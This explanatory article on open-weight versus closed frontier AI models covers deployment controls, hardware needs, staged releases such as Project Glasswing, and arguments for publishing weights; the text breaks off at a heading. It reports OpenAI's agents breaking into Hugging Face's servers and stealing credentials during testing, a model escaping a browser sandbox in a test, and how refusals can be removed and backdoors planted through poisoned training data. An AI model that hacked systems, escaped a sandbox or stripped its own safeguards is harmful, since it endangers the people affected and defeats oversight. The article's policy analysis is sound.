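# Advanced AI in controlled institutions and on widely owned computers: how the risks differ and how spread can be limited

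## What changes when a model leaves the institution that built it

An advanced AI model can run in a data centre its developer controls or on a computer someone else owns. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models but run them only in data centres they control, while several Chinese companies publish theirs for anyone to copy. This matters for safety because most ways of controlling a model, such as checking who uses it, watching for misuse, fixing a fault or switching it off, require control of the computer it runs on.

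### The basic terms

A model leaves the institution that built it as a file of *weights*, the billions or even trillions of numbers it learns in *training*. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model is called *inference*. The weights stay fixed, and the computer combines them with the user's text to produce an answer. Inference needs far less computing power than training, so a person who could never afford to build a model may well be able to run one.

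The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through a hosted service. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that most releases leave out the training data and training code. This omission makes little difference to control, since anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A *frontier model*, open or closed, is one of the most capable at a given date.

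People who download a model often change it. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further, usually on a small set of chosen examples, and changes its behaviour for a small fraction of the original training cost. *Quantisation* stores each weight in fewer bits, so the model needs less memory but loses some quality. *Distillation* trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, and developers use it to give a small model much of a large model's skill.

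Dangerous information was available before language models existed, so a model's ability to supply some of it is only weak evidence that releasing the model adds risk. The usual measure is *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. If a new open-weight model only offers what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, Tse and colleagues consider its marginal risk minimal.

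### Four stages in the life of a model

By the end of July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI had taken its model Kimi K3 through three of the four stages that matter here.

In the first stage, only the developer's own staff use the model. The announcement of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) says that an early version did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in development, rewriting low-level routines so that chips run them faster. At that point Moonshot AI could decide who logged in, record every session and end the model's activity by stopping a program. Such controls can still fail. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, according to CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The weights can also be stolen, and a thief who copies them can use them as if they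 had been published.

Moonshot AI then opened K3 to the public through its website, its apps and an API (an interface through which customers' own programs send requests), but kept the weights private. A developer that hosts its model this way can detect misuse and respond to it, because requests pass through a system it runs. Anthropic, for example, found people using its closed model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned the accounts, reported them and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News.

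Hosting a model does not always prevent misuse, though. Tse and colleagues note that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards through the fine-tuning services some providers offer, and that a provider sees little of what customers do with the answers.

On 27 July Moonshot AI put K3's full weights on Hugging Face, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Anyone could then copy the files to their own machine, disconnect it from the internet, and use the model without an account. The controls on Moonshot AI's own service remained, but users who disliked them could now use the model elsewhere.

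The fourth stage is a version that runs on *consumer hardware*, meaning computers and graphics cards that private buyers can purchase without a licence. K3 is far too large for that, but home users generally get a large model's abilities through a smaller model trained on its outputs. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 and some much smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists one of them at about 33 billion parameters (weights). That model is small enough to run on a gaming computer, but it is a different and weaker model than R1.

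The controls fall away unevenly along the path:

| Control | Internal use only | Hosted service | Downloadable weights | Runs on a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Chosen staff only | Developer can vet users, cap their use and close accounts | None from the developer; the cost of hardware still keeps most people out | None; a gaming computer is enough |
| Monitoring | Developer can log every session | Developer can scan requests and answers | None by the developer; a company that rents out the servers may see something | None |
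| Refusals | Trained refusals and separate filters, which staff may switch off for tests | Trained refusals and separate filters | Trained refusals only, and users can remove them | Trained refusals only, and users can remove them |
| Patches | Reach every user at once | Reach every user at once | Reach only those who install them | Reach only those who install them |
| Withdrawal | Possible | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
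| Tracing misuse to a user | Through staff logins | Usually possible, through account and payment records | Rarely possible; a server company's records may help | No central record to search |

A model may refuse a dangerous request because it was trained to, or a separate program may screen requests and answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the screening program. The trained tendency to refuse is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but fine-tuning can remove it. Researchers are still trying to make that harder.

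A developer can fix a fault in a hosted model by correcting the one system that everybody uses. If the model is open-weight, the fault is also present in the products and modified versions that others have derived from it, and each owner may or may not install the correction.

Publishing a model's weights also changes what a safety test has to measure. The developer of a closed model can test the system as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues argue that the developer of an open-weight model must instead test for the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from the weights. They conclude that an open-weight model should be treated as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one, so a skill that is tolerable behind an API might be too risky to publish. Z.AI, a co-author of their framework, publishes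 its own weights, so the rule would apply to its own releases.

### Why publication cannot be undone

If Moonshot AI deleted K3 from Hugging Face, copies would still circulate. A download is a perfect copy, it works without contacting the developer, and whoever has it can copy it again. At least one other Hugging Face account has a copy of Moonshot AI's files, and the chip maker NVIDIA distributes a version it has re-quantised into a different 4-bit format. Moonshot AI could ask both to stop, but it cannot ask everyone who has the files on a private disk, because it does not know who they are.

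Both sides of the debate over open weights accept that a release cannot be undone. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July whose signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, argues against restrictions on open weights. It also acknowledges that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which did not sign, wrote that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". The two sides disagree about how much harm follows and what governments should do about it.

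A downloaded model also keeps its faults unless the user updates it. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University quoted in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), observes that a user can keep an older version even after the developer discovers a serious vulnerability in it. The developer of a hosted service can retire the faulty version for everyone, but when the weights are published, anyone who wants to use the fault has a strong reason to ignore the update.

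Licences help only a little, because courts cannot enforce them against people who can't be found. Moonshot AI published K3 under its own licence, and a company with a legal department will presumably respect the terms. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on use do not reliably survive when other people modify a model and upload the result.

A developer can move gradually toward publishing a model's weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine its model GLM-5.3 in a controlled setting, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Another intermediate option is to let only approved users download the model, so that researchers can study the weights directly. This reduces the number of copies at the start, but each approved user then has a file that can leak. If a model turns out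 to be too dangerous after publication, the framework has no procedure for recalling it and relies on measures in the surrounding ecosystem, such as action by the platforms that distribute models.

### What it takes to run a model

Anyone can download K3, but almost nobody can run it at home, and the obstacle is memory. To answer at a usable speed, a computer has to keep the weights in fast memory, normally the memory on its graphics cards. The amount follows from a short formula:

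memory in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for published models, a model with 40 billion parameters needs 40 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 80 billion bytes, or 80 gigabytes (GB), of memory. The division by 8 converts bits to bytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB. Quantised to 4 bits per weight, the same model needs only 20 GB, so it fits on the card and leaves 12 GB for working memory, where the model keeps intermediate results for all the text it has read and written so far. These results take up more space as a conversation gets longer, so a card with no room left after loading the weights is not much use.

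Epoch AI says such a card costs under $2,500 and estimates that it can run models about as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the "real-world" gap may be somewhat longer.

The same formula shows why K3 is out of reach. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI already publishes it at 4 bits per weight. That comes to 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB), which would fill 44 gaming cards. At Epoch AI's price, the cards would cost up to $110,000, not including the machines to hold them or a way to connect them.

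K3's files are actually a little larger, at about 1.56 TB, according to a deployment report that a user posted on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. Part of the difference comes from the number format, which stores an extra scaling factor for every block of 32 weights, and some parts of a model usually stay at higher precision. Holding the files would therefore take about 49 cards, which still leaves no room for working memory.

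Even quantised to one bit per weight, which would probably damage the model badly, K3 would take up 350 GB and need eleven gaming cards to hold it.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only 16 of its 896 expert blocks for each token (a word or a piece of one). Its model card therefore gives 104 billion *activated* parameters. This design saves a great deal of computation, but it does not save memory in the same way, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be available.

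An owner willing to wait could keep the weights on a disk and read in only those needed for each token, roughly 52 GB at 4 bits per weight. A drive that reads 10 GB a second would take about five seconds per token, or less if the weights used for every token stayed in memory. At five seconds per token, a page of text would take close to an hour, and the wait for an answer would be longer because K3 always writes out its reasoning first.

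### Who can run what

A student with a good gaming computer can therefore run the 40-billion-parameter model without any company knowing. K3 needs data-centre equipment. The user who posted the deployment report ran it on 16 Nvidia H200 cards, each with 141 GB of memory, in two linked servers. The weights took up about 103 GB on every card, and the main store for working memory got about 8 GB. The system produced around 17 tokens a second for a single request, which is quite usable. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more such processors for efficiency. Companies, large universities and governments can own machines like these, and so could a well-funded criminal group.

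Tse and colleagues sort the possible users of an open-weight model into four tiers: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single server, professional engineering teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. They expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced users. But they warn against considering each tier alone, because one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Those users could run the altered model if it fits on a gaming card, but they would lack the hardware to run an altered K3.

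Renting is the middle case. Lambda, a company that rents out servers, publishes instructions for running K3 on 16 processors in one cluster, so a customer can use the model without buying any of them. The customer has nearly all the freedom of an owner and can fine-tune the weights, leave out the filters or stay with an old version. But the server company normally has the customer's billing details and can close the account, so it gains some of the control that Moonshot AI gave up. Tse and colleagues regard identity checks and usage monitoring, by distribution platforms and by those who deploy models, as the main means of control left after a release. A server company knows how many processors a customer rents and for how long, but it does not necessarily read the data they process.

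People who accept this account still recommend different things. Advocates of *containment* want the most dangerous models to stay where the responsible institution can control who uses them and for what. Advocates of open weights want developers to publish, because they expect wide access to help defenders and prevent a few firms from gaining too much power. Others would focus on controlling chips, for instance through a *compute threshold*, an amount of computing power above which a rule applies to a model, a chip or a cluster. Some expect *diffusion*, the spread of a capability from its first developer to more and more actors, to happen whatever governments do, and would rather prepare society for it. These views overlap in practice. Amodei, for example, wants both chip controls and mandatory safety tests for open and closed models. Much of the disagreement is about five questions of fact.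 How long is the *lag* between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its arrival on a home computer? Does a capability stay with its first developer, even if that developer publishes nothing? How much danger does a private copy add? Can safeguards still work after a model is downloaded? Can chip controls affect the computers that people already own?

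## The case for keeping the most dangerous models inside controlled institutions

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the best-known advocate of containment, wrote on 27 July 2026 that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". His statement followed reports that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

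He objects to a ban on practical grounds. It would apply to American businesses, but someone planning a cyberattack is unlikely to be a legitimate American business and would keep their copy of the model. A ban would also not address the danger that worries him most, which is an authoritarian government building stronger models than the United States and using them for military superiority or repression. That government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services.

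Amodei's other concern is that private actors will misuse powerful models, or that the models will act against their developers' intentions. Here he does think open weights could be riskier, because the developer loses control of them. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He presents this as a worry for testers to check, and says it is at least as likely as the opposite possibility, that wide access favours defenders.

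The post proposes that the United States stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips alone would allow. It also proposes mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. Amodei speaks well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

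Containment becomes relevant when a model does badly in the tests. Amodei argued in an essay that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The developer of a blocked closed model can improve its filters and try again. But people can run downloaded weights without the developer's filters, so the developer of a blocked open-weight model would have to make the weights themselves safer or not release them.

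### Why irreversibility favours waiting

A developer that holds a model back in March can still publish it in June. A developer that publishes in March cannot take the model back in June, whatever it has learned in the meantime. Economists call the worth of keeping a choice open *option value*, and here only waiting keeps the choice open. The developer should withhold the model for testing when

p × L > B

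where p is the probability that testing finds a serious danger, L is the loss avoided by keeping a dangerous model private, and B is the benefit that everyone forgoes during the wait. Note that p is smaller than the probability that the danger exists, because tests miss things. Poor tests therefore weaken the case for waiting: the delay costs just as much and finds less.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has finished an open-weight model and could test it for three months before publishing it. There is a 10% chance that the model makes some kind of attack much easier, and the tests would catch half of such cases, so p is 5%. If the model is dangerous, publishing it would cause a net $5 billion of harm a year for four years, until defences are good enough, so L is $20 billion. The public would gain $100 million a month from the model, so B is $300 million for the three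 months. The developer should wait, because 5% of $20 billion is $1 billion, which is more than $300 million.

That answer assumes nobody else publishes an equally capable model. If a rival does, attackers use the rival's model, and the first developer has prevented only the harm up to that date:

| When a rival publishes an equal model | Loss avoided (L) | p × L | Better choice when B is $300 million |
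|---|---|---|---|
| Not within four years | $20 billion | $1 billion | Withhold and test |
| After 24 months | $10 billion | $500 million | Withhold and test |
| After 12 months | $5 billion | $250 million | Publish now |
| After 6 months | $2.5 billion | $125 million | Publish now |

With these numbers, the developer needs a lead of just over 14 months to justify the wait. Real leads seem to be shorter. In November, Amodei said that American companies rarely lead each other by more than a few months and rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

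But the result depends heavily on the size of the harm. If a dangerous model caused $500 billion of harm a year, which is conceivable for a pandemic, the benefit of a six-month lead would be about forty times the cost of waiting. The argument is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for harms such as fraud.

Amodei does not use this formula, but it helps explain how his measures fit together. Better tests raise p. Chip controls and action against distillation are meant to keep rivals behind for longer, which raises L. A testing rule that binds every developer would raise L further, because rivals could no longer publish an equally capable model without testing it. But an American law does not bind Moonshot AI. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective and that China's government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made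 biological weapons may be possible, since they would harm China too.

The formula also supports making the tests compulsory, because B and L fall on different people. A company that waits loses sales and part of its lead, while strangers would bear most of the harm from a bad release. A company that considers only the effects on itself will therefore publish too early. Amodei accepts the general point about his industry: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as thezvi quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

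### Project Glasswing

A developer can also let some people use a model before others. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November because it feared misuse. In the staged releases of 2026, by contrast, the developers kept the weights throughout and widened access to a hosted service.

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. The project gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and several security companies. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.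 Participants used the model through Anthropic's API or three large cloud services, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

The purpose was to give defenders what Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) calls "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models became generally available or reached criminals. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It was then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining.

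By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. One flaw it found, in a cryptography library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine.

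These are the company's own counts, and it had an obvious interest in them, but there has been some outside checking. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the rating. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in developing exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw.

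It is harder to say how much of the gain came from restricting access. Anthropic acknowledges that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws. Finding flaws is also of little use until someone repairs them. The people who maintain open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since the usual 90-day disclosure period had barely begun, but some maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

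Repairs can make a short lead worthwhile. In the invented example, a rival publishes after six months, leaving three and a half years of harm worth $17.5 billion. Suppose defenders use the six months to cut that later harm by a fifth. This raises the loss avoided by $3.5 billion to $6 billion, and 5% of that is $300 million, exactly what waiting costs. The developer should withhold the model if defenders would patch more than this, but if they would patch little, a six-month head start mostly just delays the harm.

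Anthropic later released the capability more widely. On 9 June it announced Fable 5, a public model of the same class that redirects some risky questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In August, Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't prompt the model themselves, so they can't ask it to write an attack.

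By November Anthropic was selling one underlying model under two names, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public gets Fable 5.2, while vetted security teams and life scientists get Mythos 5.2, which has different safeguards. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. This arrangement depends on Anthropic keeping the weights private, because publishing them would give everyone the Mythos version.

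Hosting also made a recall possible. After Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. No government could have enforced a similar order against the copies of K3 on private disks.

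### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took a similar approach in September with GPT-6 Astra, though it restricted certain uses of the model more tightly than access to it. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. In one expert-led test, Astra escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

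OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of an older model, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI released Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for defenders, on 3 September, and planned to give paying ChatGPT users and outside developers access within days. The public version can review code for security but blocks attempts to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

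OpenAI gave full use of Astra's hacking skills to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to widen this access through a programme called Daybreak Blue after seeing how the model performed.

*Path to Astra* gives no count of the flaws defenders repaired, so nobody can compare its benefits with those Anthropic claims. OpenAI says the delay led to better protection. In its tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past separate filters and monitoring.

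Legitimate users bear some of the burden of this protection. OpenAI warned that the checks might slow or stop honest work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to hacking. The staggered launch annoyed enough customers that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, apologised, TechRadar reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. These burdens belong in B and continue after testing ends.

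### Who controls the institutions

Critics see a commercial motive in Anthropic's position, since it sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones. When the company declined to sign the July industry letter defending open weights, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and others accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He opposes such a ban, and the tests he wants would also apply to Anthropic's models.

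He also wrote in October that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June out of caution. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog article from Tech Trenches, quotes the post.

The reply fairly answers the charge that he wants a ban. It answers the charge of self-interest less fully, because his other measures would help Anthropic too. Chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation would protect its outputs. Mandatory tests would presumably burden Anthropic less than a smaller company that had just crossed the capability threshold. A company can profit from a rule and still be right about the danger, but others should estimate p and L too.

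Another problem with staged access is that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios described in its article on "kingmakers". A small software firm outside the programme may face attackers with a comparable model before it gets one. In June, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but it had admitted only about 200 organisations.

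Containment also leaves the strongest models with the companies that built them. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Outsiders cannot test such a model unless the company gives them access.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law to put AI companies under outside supervision. It would require risk assessments and independent tests, and place evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's. Government agencies or testers they license would run the tests. The law would provide a way to block the training or deployment of models whose abilities had outpaced their safeguards. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly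 to improve its alignment and the security of its weights.

Outsiders still have to take the companies' word for much of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to give evaluators access, but thezvi, who supports the idea, reports that neither gives them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets.

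## The case for publishing model weights

On 24 July 2026 Microsoft and 24 other companies and organisations published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter urging US policymakers to support open-weight models. Three days earlier the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had told CNBC that the government could sanction Chinese companies for stealing American technology, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a repost of CNBC's report. The letter never mentions China, as Huxiu's Chinese commentary *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* ("An open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", 2026) notes in its title.

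Microsoft and its co-signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want it to accept distillation as a normal technique and to deal with unlawful copying of closed models through narrower laws. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but, as Hindustan Times' *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe* points out, they never say which weights are safe to publish.

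### The signatories and their interests

Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories on the day of publication, not including OpenAI, Google or Amazon. A day later, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) put the number at 32, including OpenAI. By 3 August, Microsoft listed more than 270, including Google and Amazon. The software developer Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that Anthropic had not signed.

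Many signatories would profit from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Hugging Face distributes them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that Amazon and Microsoft can host any published model for their customers. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that would otherwise pay closed developers' prices. Huxiu noticed that both investors signed alongside the American Innovators Network, a lobby group whose founding they had led, so the same interest appears on the list three times.

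Closed developers have the opposite interest, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) explained. CNBC reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. On the day of the letter, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies with most to gain from a crackdown. Two of the three then signed the letter, which fits poorly with an explanation based on commercial interest, though both publish some open models and signing a letter requires little of them.

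Neither side's arguments are wrong just because that side profits from them. The signatories and other supporters of open weights make four main arguments, which do not all support publishing the same models.

### Outside scrutiny

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, where anyone can read the code and report a fault. Huxiu objects that nobody can read weights line by line the way a programmer reads source code, though outsiders can still usefully test a published model.

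Testers who have the weights can do more than testers who only have an API. They can watch the model's internal values as it works, change them and see what happens. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, an American company that published the weights of its model Inkling in July, describes two discoveries that required direct access to weights. Researchers found that a single direction in a model's internal values can control whether it refuses, so removing that direction removes the refusals. They also found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Developers that keep their weights private train refusals too, so they presumably learned something from this work.

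Foreign researchers can run the same tests. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that this makes open weights a promising subject for talks between the two governments, because neither has to take the other's word for how a model behaves.

But testing cannot show that a model is free of hidden behaviours. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents created a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger later. A tester who does not know the trigger may never see the behaviour. Tse and colleagues add that scrutiny helps only if people have the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

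Researchers could also study weights that are never published. Thinking Machines itself proposes giving vetted safety researchers access before release. But the developer then chooses which researchers get access, and it may not choose its harshest critics. The need for scrutiny is therefore a good reason to give outsiders access that the developer cannot veto, but this need not involve publishing the weights.

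### Defenders and the break-in at Hugging Face

The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Their best evidence is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out while OpenAI was testing its models. The agents got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, stole passwords and keys, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face then had to sort through a log of more than 17,000 events, and it wanted AI models to read most of it.

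According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the investigators first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. The investigators had to submit real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the team had tried Anthropic's Fable 5.

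The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on the company's own servers. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys in hours rather than the usual days. The team also never had to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company's systems.

David Sacks, the White House adviser, complained of similar refusals. He claimed that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would not work on, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. His claim deserves less weight than Hugging Face's account because it was a social media post by someone who had already taken a side.

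The Hugging Face case shows that a safeguard can hurt the victim of an attack, but it gives less support to publishing the strongest models. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigators, even though UK figures quoted by the Manhattan Institute put the best open Chinese models months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. A closed provider could also have vetted the investigators beforehand and given them a model that would do the work, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for some security teams. Hugging Face says the incident "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

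But a company that has never had a break-in may not think to apply for vetting, and it can't wait for approval in the middle of one. Anyone with the hardware can download weights without approval. A reader asked under Hugging Face's post whether smaller firms could do the same, and another replied that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers would be enough for GLM-5.2.

A harder problem with the claim that defenders need equal models is that publishing a model also gives it to attackers who did not have one as good. An attacker needs only one unpatched system, while defenders have to repair them all, and Project Glasswing found flaws faster than some open-source maintainers could patch them. Thinking Machines considers the net effect uncertain for this reason, although it publishes weights itself.

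The models that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a developer that had not published their weights. A ban on open weights would not have stopped the attack, and it would have left the investigators without the open-weight tool they used.

### Dependence on a few providers

In June, the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5. Supporters of containment could see this as a successful recall, but it cut off customers who had built products on the model. Many of these developers moved to GLM-5.2, according to the Hindustan Times, and the Chinese model, which cost a sixth as much, overtook Anthropic's on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

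The signatories call closed models "single points of failure". A provider can suffer a breach, lose a dispute with its government or raise its prices, and any of these affects every customer at once. A company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it.

Open weights protect users against losing a service, but a model with open weights may still share a fault with thousands of others. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open models underlie many applications, one flaw can cause failures in all of them at once.

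Publishing weights also has mixed effects on economic power. Once weights are public, any company with servers can sell access to the model, and competition among hosts pushes the price down toward the cost of computing. In a separate letter of 22 July, more than 200 start-ups warned the government that restrictions on foreign models could leave a few AI giants with a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

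But cheap access to a finished model does not give anyone the means to build the next one, and developers can stop publishing at any time. China's Commerce Ministry had reportedly considered restricting foreign downloads, according to the Hindustan Times article. If it did so, users would keep the copies they had, but these would slowly fall behind newer models. The Manhattan Institute says that by April, Chinese developers' models handled more than 45% of the weekly text on OpenRouter. Some American start-ups therefore now depend on a few Chinese companies instead of a few American ones, at least for new versions.

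Advocates of openness have a better argument about the long term. A company or government that alone controls the strongest models could use them to extend its lead, and others might never catch up. Such concentrated power may be as hard to reverse as a release. The option-value calculation in the previous section leaves this out, because B counts only the benefits that people forgo during a wait of a few months. If waiting becomes a permanent policy for the best models, B keeps growing, and it should include the risk that those who hold the models abuse them. Nobody knows how large that risk is, but omitting it biases the calculation towards secrecy.

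### Local use

Some users can't send their data to a hosted service, because the law or a contract requires it to stay on their premises, or because they have no reliable internet. Tse and colleagues also mention that commercial developers may neglect speakers of languages with little written material and professions with specialised tasks. With the weights, these groups can fine-tune a model themselves. A business can also fine-tune a model on its private records, using equipment it controls, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) explains.

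The value of these benefits is hard to estimate. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models. They relied instead on research about open-source software, including a 2024 estimate that such software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. That research may not be a good guide to the value of weights, which are harder to read and repair than source code.

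Privacy requires the weights to be on the user's own machine. Thinking Machines' Tinker service lets customers fine-tune a model that the company hosts. This gives them much of the flexibility of having the weights, but their data still goes to the provider.

However, local users seldom need a model with dangerous abilities. A clinic that wants summaries of patient notes can use one that runs on a gaming graphics card, and it doesn't need a model that writes exploits. A model as large as Kimi K3 would also give the clinic less privacy, because the clinic would probably have to rent servers to run it. Local use is a very good reason not to ban open weights in general, but it does little to justify publishing a frontier model that has failed its safety tests.

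### Publishing with conditions

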